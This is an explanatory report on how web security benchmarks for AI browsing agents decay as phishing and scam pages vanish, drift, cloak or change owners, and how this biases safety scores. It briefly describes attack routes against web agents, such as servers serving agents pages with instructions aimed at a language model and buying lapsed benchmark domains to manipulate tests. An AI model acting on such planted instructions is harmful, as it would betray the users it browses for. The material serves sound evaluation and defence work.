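# Evaluation decay when AI safety benchmarks depend on live and short-lived web content

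## What does it mean for a web security benchmark to decay?

A web security benchmark is a set of tests that measures how safely an AI model behaves when it uses the web. The model is tested as a web agent, which means it operates a browser to carry out a user's request. Some benchmarks send the agent to real phishing, scam or malware pages, and others to ordinary websites that their owners keep editing. Evaluation decay is the benchmark's gradual loss of its ability to give the same measurement, or a meaningful one, as the chosen pages change or disappear. This matters to anyone who reads a published safety score, because the score stays the same after the pages used to measure it have changed.

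### Web agents and malicious pages

A web agent clicks buttons, fills in forms and submits data, whereas a chatbot with a search tool mostly retrieves and summarises text. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in web agents, describes the cycle these agents share. The agent's software captures the browser's current state as a screenshot, HTML source or an accessibility tree (a structured outline of the page, the kind screen readers use). It passes this to a language model with the user's request, and the model picks the next action. A browser automation program then carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Some commercial agents launch their own browser, while others run as extensions inside the user's existing session, where the user may already be logged in to a bank or a shop.

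Malicious pages differ in what their operators want. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that counts attacks, defines phishing in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) as the theft of identity data and account credentials. Criminals do this with counterfeit websites, or with malware that intercepts usernames and passwords. Scammers usually try to get money directly, through a fake shop, a fake investment platform or a loan that requires a fee in advance. Attackers use malware pages to install software that lets them take what they want from the victim's machine.

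The categories overlap in practice. In *Beware of phishing scams impersonating courier companies via Apple iMessage*, Quek (2026) reports a recent Singapore police warning about messages that announce a failed parcel delivery. The link leads to a close imitation of the courier's website, where the victim pays a small "redelivery service fee" and then enters banking details and a one-time password. Such scams are common. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, and one of its members put the share aimed at logistics and shipping companies at 9.6%.

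### How a page becomes a test item

A test item is one page or website paired with a task and a rule for scoring what the agent does. In an invented example, criminals break into a small florist's website and plant a copy of the login page of a courier called Wrenpost. A benchmark team finds the page's address in a feed of reported phishing pages and records it with the label "phishing". The task, worded as a user might word it, is to open the link in a delivery message and rebook the parcel. The team gives the agent a dummy Wrenpost account. Under the scoring rule, the agent fails if it submits the account's password on the planted page, and passes if it stops and warns the user.

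Real benchmarks follow much the same plan. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the outcome from the website's event log, since an agent may voice suspicion and still pay. The deception rate is the share of scam episodes in which the agent takes the harmful final action. A benchmark also needs legitimate pages, because an agent that refused every task would have a deception rate of zero but be useless.

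The Wrenpost item depends on an unstated assumption that the page the agent sees on the day of the test is the same one the team saw when it wrote the label and the rule.

### Four fates of the Wrenpost page

The florist's hosting company may notice the intrusion and delete the planted page. The removal of a malicious page by a host, registrar, authority or its own operator is called a takedown. An agent that follows the link now gets a "404 Not Found" error or no response. This failure of a web address to return a page is called link rot. Because link rot affects malicious pages quickly, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) fetched pages within minutes of each report for *PhreshPhish*, a phishing dataset from the software company OpenText. With the page gone, the agent has no login form to fill in, so it cannot fail the test and a pass means little. If the team drops the item, it adds to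 the benchmark's attrition, the loss of test items between collection and scoring.

Alternatively, the page stays up but the criminals change it, replacing the password form with one that asks for a redelivery fee, payable by card. The page is still malicious, so its label is still right, but the scoring rule checks only for a password, and an agent that enters a card number passes. A change in what a working address shows is called content drift, and it is harder to notice than link rot. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) point out that a dead web link in a scientific paper produces an error message, while a reader who follows a drifted one can't tell that anything has changed. They compared archived copies from around the time of publication with the live pages and found that the text had drifted for over 75% of the references they could check. The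 pace varied widely, with one observatory's homepage changing almost beyond recognition in about three months, while a table on an astronomy institute's site was identical after 19 years.

Automated checks can miss drift too. *SemLink* (2026), a paper on software that verifies hyperlinks, describes addresses that return the success code "200 OK" but deliver a domain-parking page or a generic homepage. A script that checks only the code would count the Wrenpost page as live.

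A third possibility is that the page stays unchanged but cloaking hides it from the tester. Cloaking means showing malicious content to likely victims and an error or harmless page to others. The criminals' server checks where a request comes from and what browser it declares, and serves the fake login only to visitors who resemble the courier's customers. A web agent running on a rented cloud server may not resemble them. It might get an error, which the team would see as false downtime, meaning that a live page appears dead to an automated visitor because it blocks that visitor. Or the server might redirect the agent to the genuine Wrenpost site, where logging in is safe. If the agent logged in there, a scoring rule that counts any password submission as a failure would wrongly record one.

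Cloaking is too common for testers to treat as a rare nuisance, though estimates depend on what is counted. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to set up phishing sites, that found cloaking code in 96.52% of them. That figure probably overstates the share of live pages that cloak, since a kit can contain the code without its buyer switching it on. The paper also cites a crawl of 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, in which the share with cloaking rose from about 23% to 34%. Those figures probably understate the share, since the crawl looked for cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser and would miss a server that turns the crawler away.

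Finally, the florist may clean up the website. The address now loads a catalogue of tulips, but the benchmark still lists it as phishing. This is label drift, in which a page recorded as malicious still loads but no longer shows the malicious content. An agent that reports finding no parcel form there has not resisted an attack, but a rule that checks only whether a password was submitted counts it as having done so.

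Wrong labels like these are common in existing data. When Dalton and colleagues ran their cleaning procedure on two older phishing datasets, it removed 65.5% of the "phishing" samples from one and 43.8% from the other. Not all of that is label drift, because the procedure also discards duplicates and empty files. But pages with titles such as "404 Not Found" alone made up nearly half of the phishing samples in the first dataset and about a quarter in the second, so error pages had been saved and labelled as attacks. Both datasets were built for training and testing phishing detectors, and their percentages should not be assumed to hold for agent benchmarks. They do show that saving a page does not prevent a wrong label if the threat was already gone when the copy was made.

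These kinds of decay overlap. Label drift is often content drift that removed the threat, and a tester who sees only an error cannot immediately tell whether link rot or cloaking caused it. They are still worth distinguishing because each breaks a different part of the test item. Link rot removes the page, content drift can change the page so that the scoring rule no longer fits, cloaking shows the tester something different from what a victim sees, and label drift makes the answer key wrong.

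### Live tests, snapshots and replicas

A benchmark team has some choice about how much its test depends on the changing web. In a live test, the agent visits the real page on the open internet, as in WebVoyager, which tests general browsing ability on 15 websites. A snapshot is a saved copy of a page or browsing session, anything from a screenshot to a full recording of network traffic. Mind2Web, another general benchmark, scores agents on cached pages. A replica is a working website that researchers rebuild and serve in a closed environment. WebArena does this with four self-contained web applications, and ScamWorld does it with scam sites.

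None of the three is best in every respect. Ishmam and Marino (2026) observe in *TIMEWARP* that simulated sites behave the same way every time but don't capture how the web changes, whereas live sites do change but don't allow controlled study. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) add in *WebForge* that controlled environments tend to lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays that an agent meets on the real web.

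### Reproducibility and validity

This trade-off arises from two separate demands on a test, reproducibility and validity. A test is reproducible if another team can rerun it and get the same result, within chance. It is valid if its score measures the safety property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, traces the idea of validity to psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Resistance to online fraud is somewhat similar, because researchers observe behaviour on particular pages but make claims about pages in general.

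Suppose the benchmark team saves the Wrenpost login page with every script and image, and two years later another laboratory runs the same agent on the copy and gets the same result. Suppose also that criminals have by then given up on courier passwords and moved to the pattern in the Singapore warning, which starts with a small fee. The frozen test is still fully reproducible, but it is much less valid. The change of scam matters because Wu and colleagues found that agents went ahead in 28% of scams involving payments, against 2% of those requesting credentials, card details or wallet access. A benchmark made up of old password pages could therefore keep producing a low, stable deception rate that is weak evidence of what the agent would do with a redelivery fee. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion in a different field, the use of language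 models to measure institutional communication. It found that high reproducibility was evidence of a consistent procedure but was not sufficient to establish validity.

Suppose a team sends the agent to 200 phishing pages reported that same morning. The threats are current and the servers are the criminals' own, so the test is very realistic. A second team that tries the same list a month later will find many of the pages gone. If it collects 200 fresh pages instead, it is running the same procedure on different items. If the two deception rates differ, the teams cannot tell from the rates alone whether the agent has changed or the pages have. A score can change even when the agent's outputs do not. When *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, rejudged a fixed set of agent outputs against the live web, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% in 30 days.

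But the live test is more valid than the frozen one only if its pages show the agent the real threat. If a third of those 200 pages use cloaking to serve the agent an error instead, part of the live score measures how the agent handles error messages.

### Saturation and contamination

Benchmarks also age for reasons unrelated to the web pages in them. Saturation occurs when models score at or near the maximum, so the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Contamination occurs when test items or their answers leak into training data, and the score then reflects memorisation as much as generalisation (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) names saturation and contamination as the primary drivers of benchmark degradation. Reference answers can also go out of date, which makes the items that depend on them unreliable. *AI Evaluation Should Require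 Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists this problem, which is closer to the subject of this report, alongside saturation and contamination.

A benchmark's age is not enough to tell which of these has happened. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that age and test set size had the most consistent association with saturation, but the pages in an older web benchmark have also had longer to vanish. Rerunning an unchanged agent helps tell the cases apart. Its score will stay the same on a saturated benchmark, and also on a contaminated one, because the leak helps only models trained after it. If the score shifts by more than chance, something in the test has changed, and on a live benchmark the most likely cause is the pages. This check misses cases like the frozen Wrenpost page, where the score stays the same even though the threat has changed.

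Security benchmarks have an added difficulty because decay can look like saturation. A broken page on an ordinary benchmark usually makes the agent fail its task, which lowers the score, but a dead phishing page cannot deceive the agent, so the agent appears to have resisted. A deception rate close to zero may therefore mean that agents have learned to resist phishing or that much of the test set has gone offline. Distinguishing the two requires a record of what the agent saw on each page.

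The remedies also conflict. Replacing old items with fresh ones reduces contamination, but *Benchmark Health Index* notes that it makes scores harder to compare over time. Publishing a snapshot of the Wrenpost page keeps the item stable, but the page and its label may then end up in the next model's training data. That model might recognise the Wrenpost page and still enter its user's password on a similar phishing page for another courier.

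## How long do malicious pages last, and how can a tester tell when one is gone?

Most phishing pages disappear within a day of somebody reporting them, though a minority stay up for weeks. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which has the most detailed recent figures, followed 286,237 phishing URLs over five months and found a median lifespan of 5.46 hours. A benchmark team that collects addresses in the morning and runs its agent in the afternoon could find about half of them dead. Some of those may still be live, because a page that returns an error to one visitor can work for another.

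### Checking 286,237 pages every half hour

The URLs came from the APWG's exchange, where security vendors, banks and internet providers pool their reports. The exchange supplies little more than an address and the name of the impersonated brand, so Lee and colleagues built a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, to find out which URLs still worked. It opened each page in a Chromium browser with plug-ins that disguise automation, and saved the server's response code, a screenshot and the HTML. The crawler returned every 30 minutes until three visits in a row had failed, at which point the study counted the page as gone.

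Waiting for three failures helps avoid mistaking a temporary outage for a page's end. The paper reports at least one failure on 42% of sites, presumably not counting the final one, so treating a page as gone after one failure would have cut many lifespans short. Even with the three-failure rule, 9,164 URLs (3.2%) started responding again later. The true number is probably higher, since the crawler normally stopped checking after three failures.

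The mean lifespan was 54.04 hours, ten times the median. A few long-lived pages pull the mean up, including one imitating Microsoft that lasted 38 days. The mean is also less trustworthy than the median because it conflicts with other figures in the paper. The paper reports separate averages for the 18.41% of URLs that Google's blocklist caught (55.89 hours) and the other 81.59% (35.96 hours), but their weighted average is about 39.6 hours, not 54. A page that lasts 54 hours should also receive over 100 half-hourly visits, yet the crawler averaged 9.58 visits per URL, which the paper converts to 4.79 hours. These figures cannot all be averages over the same pages on the same schedule.

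Lifespans also varied by brand. Pages imitating three delivery companies (USPS, DHL and Evri) had median lifespans between 1.71 and 1.89 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for Facebook and 12.62 for Instagram. Evri had the shortest median and the longest mean of the ten most imitated brands, because about half of the pages imitating it disappeared within 1.71 hours while a few stayed up for weeks.

That suggests the Wrenpost page, the invented courier login from the previous section, would last less than two hours. But where the page is hosted may matter more than the brand it imitates. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) classified 90% of USPS-themed phishing domains as maliciously registered, meaning that criminals had bought the name for phishing, compared with 58% of Facebook-themed ones. Criminals can abandon such names after a few hours. The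 Wrenpost page, however, is on a florist's hacked website and may stay there until the florist or the hosting company notices.

Lee and colleagues also recorded how each page failed. In their count by domain, 67.23% of failures were names that no longer resolved, meaning the Domain Name System (DNS) did not translate them into a server's address. Another 27.19% were "page not found" errors, and 5.39% were timeouts. Lee and colleagues call these causes of takedown, but they are closer to symptoms. A tester sees the same error whether a name stopped resolving because a registrar suspended it, a hosting service deleted a customer's subdomain, or the criminals abandoned it.

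A quarter of the pages (71,665) changed their appearance at least once while they were up. Pages with more than 100 recorded changes had a median life of about 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those with one change. But a crawler that checks every half hour needs about 50 hours to record 100 changes, so only long-lived pages could enter the top group. The comparison therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that frequent changes help a page evade detection. The share of pages that changed is more useful for a benchmark, because it means that content drift is common even among pages that last for hours.

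### When the clock starts

All these lifespans are measured from when a URL reaches the APWG's exchange, not from when the page goes online. Lee and colleagues argue that the gap is minimal, but *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) provides evidence against that. A day after the phishing pages in that study appeared, the same exchange listed only 38% of the self-hosted ones and 13% of those on free hosting services.

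Measuring a page's life from when it is reported distorts the results in two directions. Reported pages live longer than measured, because the time before the report isn't counted. But pages that vanish before anyone reports them never enter the data, so the typical malicious page may be shorter-lived than the typical reported one. This could partly explain why Google's figure is so much lower. Li and Bawa (2024) wrote in a product announcement, *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, but they gave no method and didn't define a site, so the number is hard to use. Benchmark teams mostly get their addresses from reports anyway, so measuring from the time of the report is right for them.

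Some researchers have instead timed phishing campaigns by when victims visited. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 paper by Oest and colleagues, used the fact that many phishing pages load images and scripts from the company they impersonate, which can then see the visits in its own logs. Lee and colleagues report that the average campaign in that paper lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that the data covered only PayPal-themed attacks. A page can remain reachable long after its last victim's visit, so the 21-hour figure does not measure how long pages stay online.

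### Why earlier studies found longer lives

For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked several thousand phishing sites twice an hour in spring 2007. Ordinary sites had a mean life of 62 hours and a median of 20. They measured one gang, rock-phish, separately because its methods differed so much from those of other phishers. The gang accounted for about half of all reported URLs. Its domains pointed to a pool of hacked machines, so when one host removed its copy, the site switched to another, which raised the median life of the gang's sites to 55 hours.

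In 2021, the security company Kaspersky reported even longer lifespans on its research blog, Securelist. It checked 5,310 links, nearly all of them phishing, every two hours for 30 days. A quarter were inactive after 13 hours and half after 94 hours, but 28.6% were still active at the end.

In date order, the medians are 20, 94 and 5.46 hours, but they can't be read as a trend because the studies used different criteria for when a page was dead. Moore and Clayton dropped a site at once if it returned a 404 error, but retried timeouts for at least 48 hours. Securelist kept checking for the whole month. Lee and colleagues gave up after three half-hourly failures. A page that went offline for an afternoon and came back would count as dead in the 2025 study but alive in the 2021 one.

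The samples differ as well. Securelist took one link per subdomain so that large campaigns wouldn't dominate, whereas Lee and colleagues counted every unique URL, which gives more weight to criminals who send many links to disposable sites. The type of hosting matters even more. In Securelist's data, half the pages on hosting services were gone within 24 hours. On domains created before June 2015, which Securelist thinks were mostly old websites that criminals had hacked, it took 688 hours for half the pages to disappear. A sample with more hacked sites will have a much longer median lifespan, even if nothing about phishing has changed.

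Criminals planted the Wrenpost page in a folder on an existing site. Securelist found that pages in folders lasted a median of 157 hours, four times the median for pages at the root of a site. Several days is therefore probably a better guess for Wrenpost's lifespan than the two hours suggested by its courier theme.

In 2007, Moore and Clayton found that phishing pages were entirely static, so any significant change meant that someone had removed or replaced the page. A quarter of pages now change while they are still up, so a tester has to look at what changed to tell whether a page is gone.

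These figures are all for phishing, and there is no reason to expect the same lifespans for web addresses that serve malware files, or for malicious software packages and agent add-ons (small programs that give an agent new abilities). The operator of a package registry can delete an item for everyone in one step, while taking down a phishing page may require action by a host, a registrar or the owner of a hacked site.

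### An illustrative survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of pages still up at each age, which helps a tester more than a median does. We can sketch one from the median and mean in the 2025 study if we assume that lifespans follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Moore and Clayton found that removal times fitted this distribution well, but the sketched curve is still an illustration rather than a measurement.

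The share still up after t hours is

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The value of μ is the logarithm of the median, ln 5.46 ≈ 1.70. The mean of a lognormal equals its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so σ = √(2 ln(54.04 / 5.46)) ≈ 2.14. For one day, (ln 24 − 1.70) / 2.14 ≈ 0.69, and about 24% of a bell curve lies above that point. The table does the same with the 2007 figures for ordinary sites and adds the shares that Securelist observed.

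| Time since the clock started | Moore and Clayton, 2007 (calculated) | Securelist, 2021 (observed) | Lee and colleagues, 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | not given | 79% |
| 1 day | 45% | 66% | 24% |
| 1 week | 8% | not given | 5% |
| 30 days | 1% | 29% | 1% |

The doubt about the mean matters little here. Using 39.6 hours instead of 54.04 changes the 2025 values to 80% for an hour, 23% for a day and 4% for a week.

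The long tail is a bigger problem, because the lognormal curve seems to miss around a third of the pages that last more than 4.5 days. The curve puts their share at 8%, but Lee and colleagues report 16.44% for pages on Google's blocklist and 11.01% for the others, which combine to about 12%. These long-lasting pages stayed up for more than 11 days on average, and they alone would add some 33 hours to the overall mean, which is why it is so far above the median.

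Of 200 freshly reported pages, about 49 would remain the next morning, 11 after a week and 2 after a month if they followed the 2025 curve. At the share Securelist observed, 57 would remain after a month. A team should expect to lose most of its list within days, but it cannot predict from published figures how many items a later team will find, so it has to record the losses itself.

### Blocklists run late

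A blocklist may not be a reliable way to find live threats or to check on old ones. Google Safe Browsing is the best known, and Chrome, Safari and Firefox use it to warn people about dangerous sites. It listed only 18.41% of the phishing URLs in Lee and colleagues' data, and took an average of 108.73 hours to list those, although the median was 5.80 hours.

The paper's best-known claim about Safe Browsing is that 83.93% of these listings came after the page had gone. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the same 83.93% as the share of takedowns that happened before the *average* detection time, which is a much weaker comparison because a few very late listings inflate the average. The medians also cast doubt on the claim. Safe Browsing's median detection time was 5.80 hours and the pages it caught had a median life of 7.86 hours, which would be odd if five in six listings had come too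 late. The data support only the conclusion that Safe Browsing missed about four-fifths of the reported URLs and was late, by an uncertain margin, for many of the rest.

Safe Browsing's coverage also depends heavily on hosting. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* found that it caught 74.2% of self-hosted phishing, with a median delay of 51 minutes, but only 18.4% of phishing on free hosting services, with a median delay of six hours. (The match with the 18.41% above is a coincidence.) A page's absence from Safe Browsing is therefore weak evidence that the page is harmless.

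Other lists are even slower. Lim and colleagues compared when blocklists picked up the same phishing domains and found that four, including the widely used PhishTank and OpenPhish, trailed the APWG by a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days. On the illustrative curve, 8% to 14% of pages would still be up by then. The comparison is rough because the delays were measured for domains, and a domain can host a new phishing page after the first has gone. Still, a team that draws its test items from a slow list will probably start with mostly dead addresses, and the live ones will be unusually long-lived.

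Blocklists also overlap very little. Lee and colleagues compared their URLs with seven other blocklists, and the largest overlap was 5.8%, with OpenPhish. Two teams that follow the same procedure in the same week but use different feeds may have almost no pages in common.

### How a live page passes for a dead one

So far, "gone" has meant that a crawler could not load the page. Criminals use cloaking to make crawlers fail, because a page that security companies cannot see is harder to report and remove. This causes false downtime, where a crawler records a page as gone while it is still live.

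In the simplest checks, the server looks at where a request comes from before it sends anything. Lists of data-centre internet addresses are easy to obtain, and a server can block all of them. It can also refuse visitors from outside the country it targets.

Other checks run inside the visitor's browser. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who inspect hardware details and mouse movements. The paper's system, also called TraceScope, sends an AI agent into suspicious pages and saves the evidence. Its own browser was vulnerable to such checks because it reported its graphics chip as SwiftShader, a software substitute, whereas an ordinary laptop would report an Apple or NVIDIA chip. Such giveaways are common in security tools. Nakano and colleagues cite an evaluation of 23 security crawlers that found too little variety in their browser fingerprints and limited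 ranges of internet addresses.

Some pages make the visitor complete a task before they show anything harmful. One that Zhang and colleagues found asked for the sum of 8 and 7, and another hid its login form behind a fake voicemail message that the visitor had to click. Agents can get through some of these gates, but not reliably. The *TraceScope* agent once answered "7 + 7" with "77". Some servers kept issuing new challenges even after correct answers, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether there is any harmful content behind them.

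Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers can recognise test credentials they have seen before. If a benchmark uses one dummy account for all its items, attackers could gradually learn to recognise it and might then show it nothing. Later runs would find more pages that appear dead than earlier runs did, and the reused account would have caused some of that increase.

Error messages can also be fake. According to *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022), 5% to 15% of phishing pages display a message such as "Page Not Found" while the server returns the normal success code, 200. A script that reads only the code would correctly count such a page as live, but the page would look gone to a person or a language model viewing a screenshot. The same script would wrongly count the parked pages described earlier as live, because they also return 200 but no longer contain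 anything malicious.

A server can use the same techniques to distinguish AI agents from people and crawlers. If an agent's browser identifies itself or has a recognisable fingerprint, the server can send people the phishing form, send crawlers an error and send the agent a third page, perhaps with instructions written for a language model. A team that checks its items with a crawler would then be checking a different page from the one its agent receives. The team can only establish what the agent was tested on from a record of what the agent itself received.

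### How much apparent death is cloaking?

Zhang and colleagues write that 61.1% of 15.7 million reported phishing URLs returned errors or timeouts to standard crawlers, and suggest that much of this was evasion. They credit the number to *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It may not be reliable as a single correction factor.

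The 61.1% failure rate is sound. Ji and colleagues took 15,747,193 URLs from the APWG between July 2021 and July 2023, and their crawler reached 6,118,654 of them. They attribute the failures to server shutdowns and network errors, such as names that did not resolve. *TraceScope* later cites them for the stronger claim that a large percentage of dead-looking URLs "are merely cloaked", but a count of failed visits cannot show that. Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence of false downtime from a small pilot, in which 18 of 71 working pages blocked an ordinary crawler, but it does not show how many of the URLs that Ji and colleagues failed to reach were still live.

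Ji and colleagues then removed error pages and small clusters of screenshots from the remaining 38.9%, and had researchers inspect the rest. That left 2,160,933 samples, or about 14% of the original list. Some genuine phishing was probably lost with the small clusters, but the drop shows that pages often load without showing an attack.

The newer *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) has a better starting point, because it used 6,020 phishing URLs that Japan's national computer emergency team had verified by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanning services failed to retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of them. Cloaking or deceptive redirection accounted for 38.8%, and a further 37.6% were inaccessible or blocked the scanner. The first group is good evidence that cloaking is widespread. The second mixes dead pages with live ones that blocked the scanner, so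 it has the same ambiguity as the 61.1%.

The problem may be growing. The share of content that scanners could not retrieve rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024. But the dataset has only 103 campaigns, so a few large ones could change the yearly figures a lot, and the data come from a Japanese source that may not resemble other feeds.

These findings mean that published lifespans partly measure how long a server kept showing a page to a particular crawler. If a phishing server blocked Lee and colleagues' crawler on its fourth visit, their data would list the page as lasting under two hours, however long it went on stealing passwords. The findings don't provide a factor to correct for this.

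### What counts as good evidence that a page is gone

A domain name that does not resolve is more informative than an error from the web server, because the visitor never reaches the criminals' server and it has no chance to inspect the visitor and send a false error. Criminals could in principle make the DNS itself answer differently by location, but Lim and colleagues found no evidence of this when they checked with ten DNS services spread across six continents. If a name fails to resolve from several places, on several occasions, that is about as good a sign as a tester can get from outside that the page is gone.

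In Lee and colleagues' count by URL, 63.67% of pages ended this way. Another 27.82% ended in "page not found", 6.80% in timeouts and 1.32% in "access forbidden". These endings are more doubtful because a live server can produce any of them for a visitor it flags as suspicious. So for more than a third of the pages recorded as gone, the error alone does not rule out cloaking. Most of these pages may well have been gone, particularly those that gave "page not found", because deleting a file from a hacked website produces that error.

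Testers can also mistake a dead page for a live one, but this error is easier to catch. A host may replace a phishing page with an account suspension notice while the address still returns a success code. To catch these cases, Securelist compared each page's title, size and digital fingerprint with those from the previous visit, and manually labelled titles as phishing, a hosting notice or a missing page. Moore and Clayton noticed in 2007 that PhishTank's monitoring regularly misclassified generic advertising pages as live phishing.

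A tester can confirm that a page is still live by revisiting it with an ordinary browser, from a home internet connection in the targeted country, and finding the malicious content. If the content does not appear, the page may be gone, or the content may be hidden from that visitor too. A careful record therefore needs a separate category for pages whose state is unknown, with the error, time and connection type for each.

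### When someone else registers the domain

Even when a malicious page is well documented as gone, it may return, because domain names usually outlast the pages on them. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. The average was 23 days for names that imitate a brand through a misspelling or similar trick. Their measurements stop when the registration ends, after which the name can go back on sale to anyone.

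Suppose the criminals behind Wrenpost had bought a lookalike domain instead of breaking into the florist's site. The registrar cancels it, the name stops resolving and the benchmark team correctly marks the page as gone. Four months later the address works again, and an automated check would report only that the page is back. But the new owner might be a company that fills unused domains with advertising, a security researcher counting stray visitors, a small business that liked the name or a second group of criminals running an investment scam.

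When an address changes owners, the old label applies only to the first owner's page. If the new site is harmless, the item has label drift, and anyone who still publishes the address as phishing is falsely accusing the new owner. If the new site is malicious, the label happens to be right, but the task and scoring rule were written for a different attack, so the earlier and later results aren't comparable.

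Publishing a benchmark's list of addresses also lets attackers see which domains future agents will visit and watch for any that lapse. For a few dollars, an attacker could buy a lapsed domain and control what the next laboratory's agent sees there. The attacker could serve a page that makes a rival's model look gullible, or attack the computer that runs the test.

Registration records help in some cases. If a domain's current registration began after the date on the benchmark's label, the domain has changed hands, or at least lapsed and been registered again, and the team should drop the item. Lim and colleagues found registration dates for 62.4% of their phishing domains in the standard registration databases, and raised that to 76.3% by adding archived domain lists and other sources. Web archives are less help. In a manual check of 1,000 maliciously registered domains, the same researchers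 found that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of 72.3%, so a team that did not save the original page will seldom be able to look up what it showed.

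## How do missing pages distort a safety score?

When some of a benchmark's pages have disappeared before a test, the team can count each missing page as one the agent handled safely, or drop the missing pages and score the rest. Either choice can distort the scores enough to rank two agents in the wrong order.

### Counting dead pages as safe

Suppose a test list has N pages. A share S of them still show the attack when the agent arrives, and the agent fails on a share p of those, so it fails N × S × p times. If the team divides the failures by the length of the whole list, the measured failure rate is

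S × p

Only p describes the agent. S describes the pages, and it falls by the hour.

Suppose agent A fails on 30% of live phishing pages and agent B fails on 60%. A team collects 200 freshly reported pages, then tests A after an hour and B after a day. On the illustrative survival curve from the previous section, 78.6% of the pages are still up after an hour and 24.5% after a day. Agent A reaches about 157 live pages and fails on 47, for a measured failure rate of 0.24 of the 200 pages. Agent B reaches 49 and fails on 29, for a rate of 0.15. B looks safer even though it is twice as easy to deceive. With this gap between the tests, B would look worse only if it failed on live pages more than 3.2 times as often as A (0.786 / 0.245).

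An agent can also seem to improve without changing. If it fails on 40% of live pages, it scores 0.31 after one hour, 0.19 after six and 0.10 after a day. A developer who tests an agent's old version in the morning and its new version in the afternoon, using the same list of pages, could mistake the loss of pages for progress.

A team that knows S can recover p by dividing the measured rate by S, as in 0.147 / 0.245 = 0.60 for agent B. But S must be the share of pages that showed the attack to that agent, which may be smaller than the share a crawler finds online. If 10 of the 49 live pages use cloaking and serve agent B an error, B fails on about 23 of the other 39. Dividing by all 49 then gives 0.48 instead of 0.60.

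### Dropping dead pages

Dropping the dead pages also leaves only live pages in the denominator. This works if the pages that vanish are, on average, as deceptive as the ones that stay. Otherwise, the score has survivorship bias, because it is based only on the kind of page that lasts.

Suppose a team collects 100 pages, 80 short-lived and 20 long-lived. The agent fails on 60% of the short-lived pages and 20% of the long-lived ones, so a test on the day of collection would give a failure rate of (48 + 4) / 100 = 0.52. By the time of the actual test, 10 short-lived and 15 long-lived pages survive. The agent fails on 6 of the short-lived pages and 3 of the long-lived ones, for a failure rate of 9 / 25 = 0.36. The rate falls because short-lived pages now make up 40% of the test instead of 80%, although the agent and the surviving pages have not changed.

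In general, if each page has its own chance of surviving and its own failure rate, the expected score on the survivors is approximately

p̄ + Cov(S, p) / S̄

where p̄ is the average failure rate over all the pages collected and S̄ the average chance of survival. The covariance, Cov(S, p), is negative when long-lasting pages tend to be less deceptive, positive when they tend to be more so, and zero when the two are unrelated. In the example it is −0.04 and S̄ is 0.25, so the bias is −0.16, which is the drop from 0.52 to 0.36. Dividing by S̄ means that even a weak link between lifespan and deceptiveness can matter a lot once most pages have gone.

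It is hard to say whether missing pages make agents look safer or less safe in practice. Lee and colleagues found that lifespans differ by brand, and Wu and colleagues found that agents' failure rates differ by type of scam, but neither study measured both lifespan and failure rate on the same pages. Long-lived pages could easily be more deceptive, since they may have lasted by also fooling the people who report phishing. Swapping the two failure rates in the example to reflect this gives a true average failure rate of 0.28 and a score of 0.44, so the agent would look worse than it is.

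The smaller sample adds random error on top of the bias. The usual 95% margin for a measured rate p on n pages is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). With all 100 pages, the score would be 0.52 ± 0.10. With 25 survivors it is 0.36 ± 0.19, a range of 0.17 to 0.55 that includes the true value only because it is so wide. If the team collected 16 times as many pages and lost them in the same proportions, it would have 400 survivors and a score of 0.36 ± 0.05, which is more precise but excludes the true value. Counting the 75 dead pages in the original sample as safe is worse, because the score becomes 0.09 ± 0.06, which is even further from the true value and still has a narrow margin.

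A team that recorded each page's type when it collected the list can correct for the change in mix. Weighting the surviving pages back to the original 80:20 split gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The corrected score has a wide margin of error, about ± 0.25, because ten pages now account for 80% of the weight. The correction also assumes that the surviving short-lived pages resemble the ones that vanished.

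Without such assumptions, the results support only a range. The agent failed on 9 of the 100 pages collected, and its behavior on the 75 dead pages is unknown, so its failure rate on the full list is between 0.09 and 0.84. Counting dead pages as safe gives 0.09, the lowest rate consistent with the results.

### How 531 phishing pages became 241

Zhang and colleagues published enough detail about TraceScope, a phishing detector, to show these losses in a real test. The test measures recall, the share of phishing pages the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing. Missing pages lower a detector's recall, though they raise an agent's safety score. If a page labelled "phishing" now shows a harmless notice, a detector that correctly calls it harmless is marked as having missed an attack.

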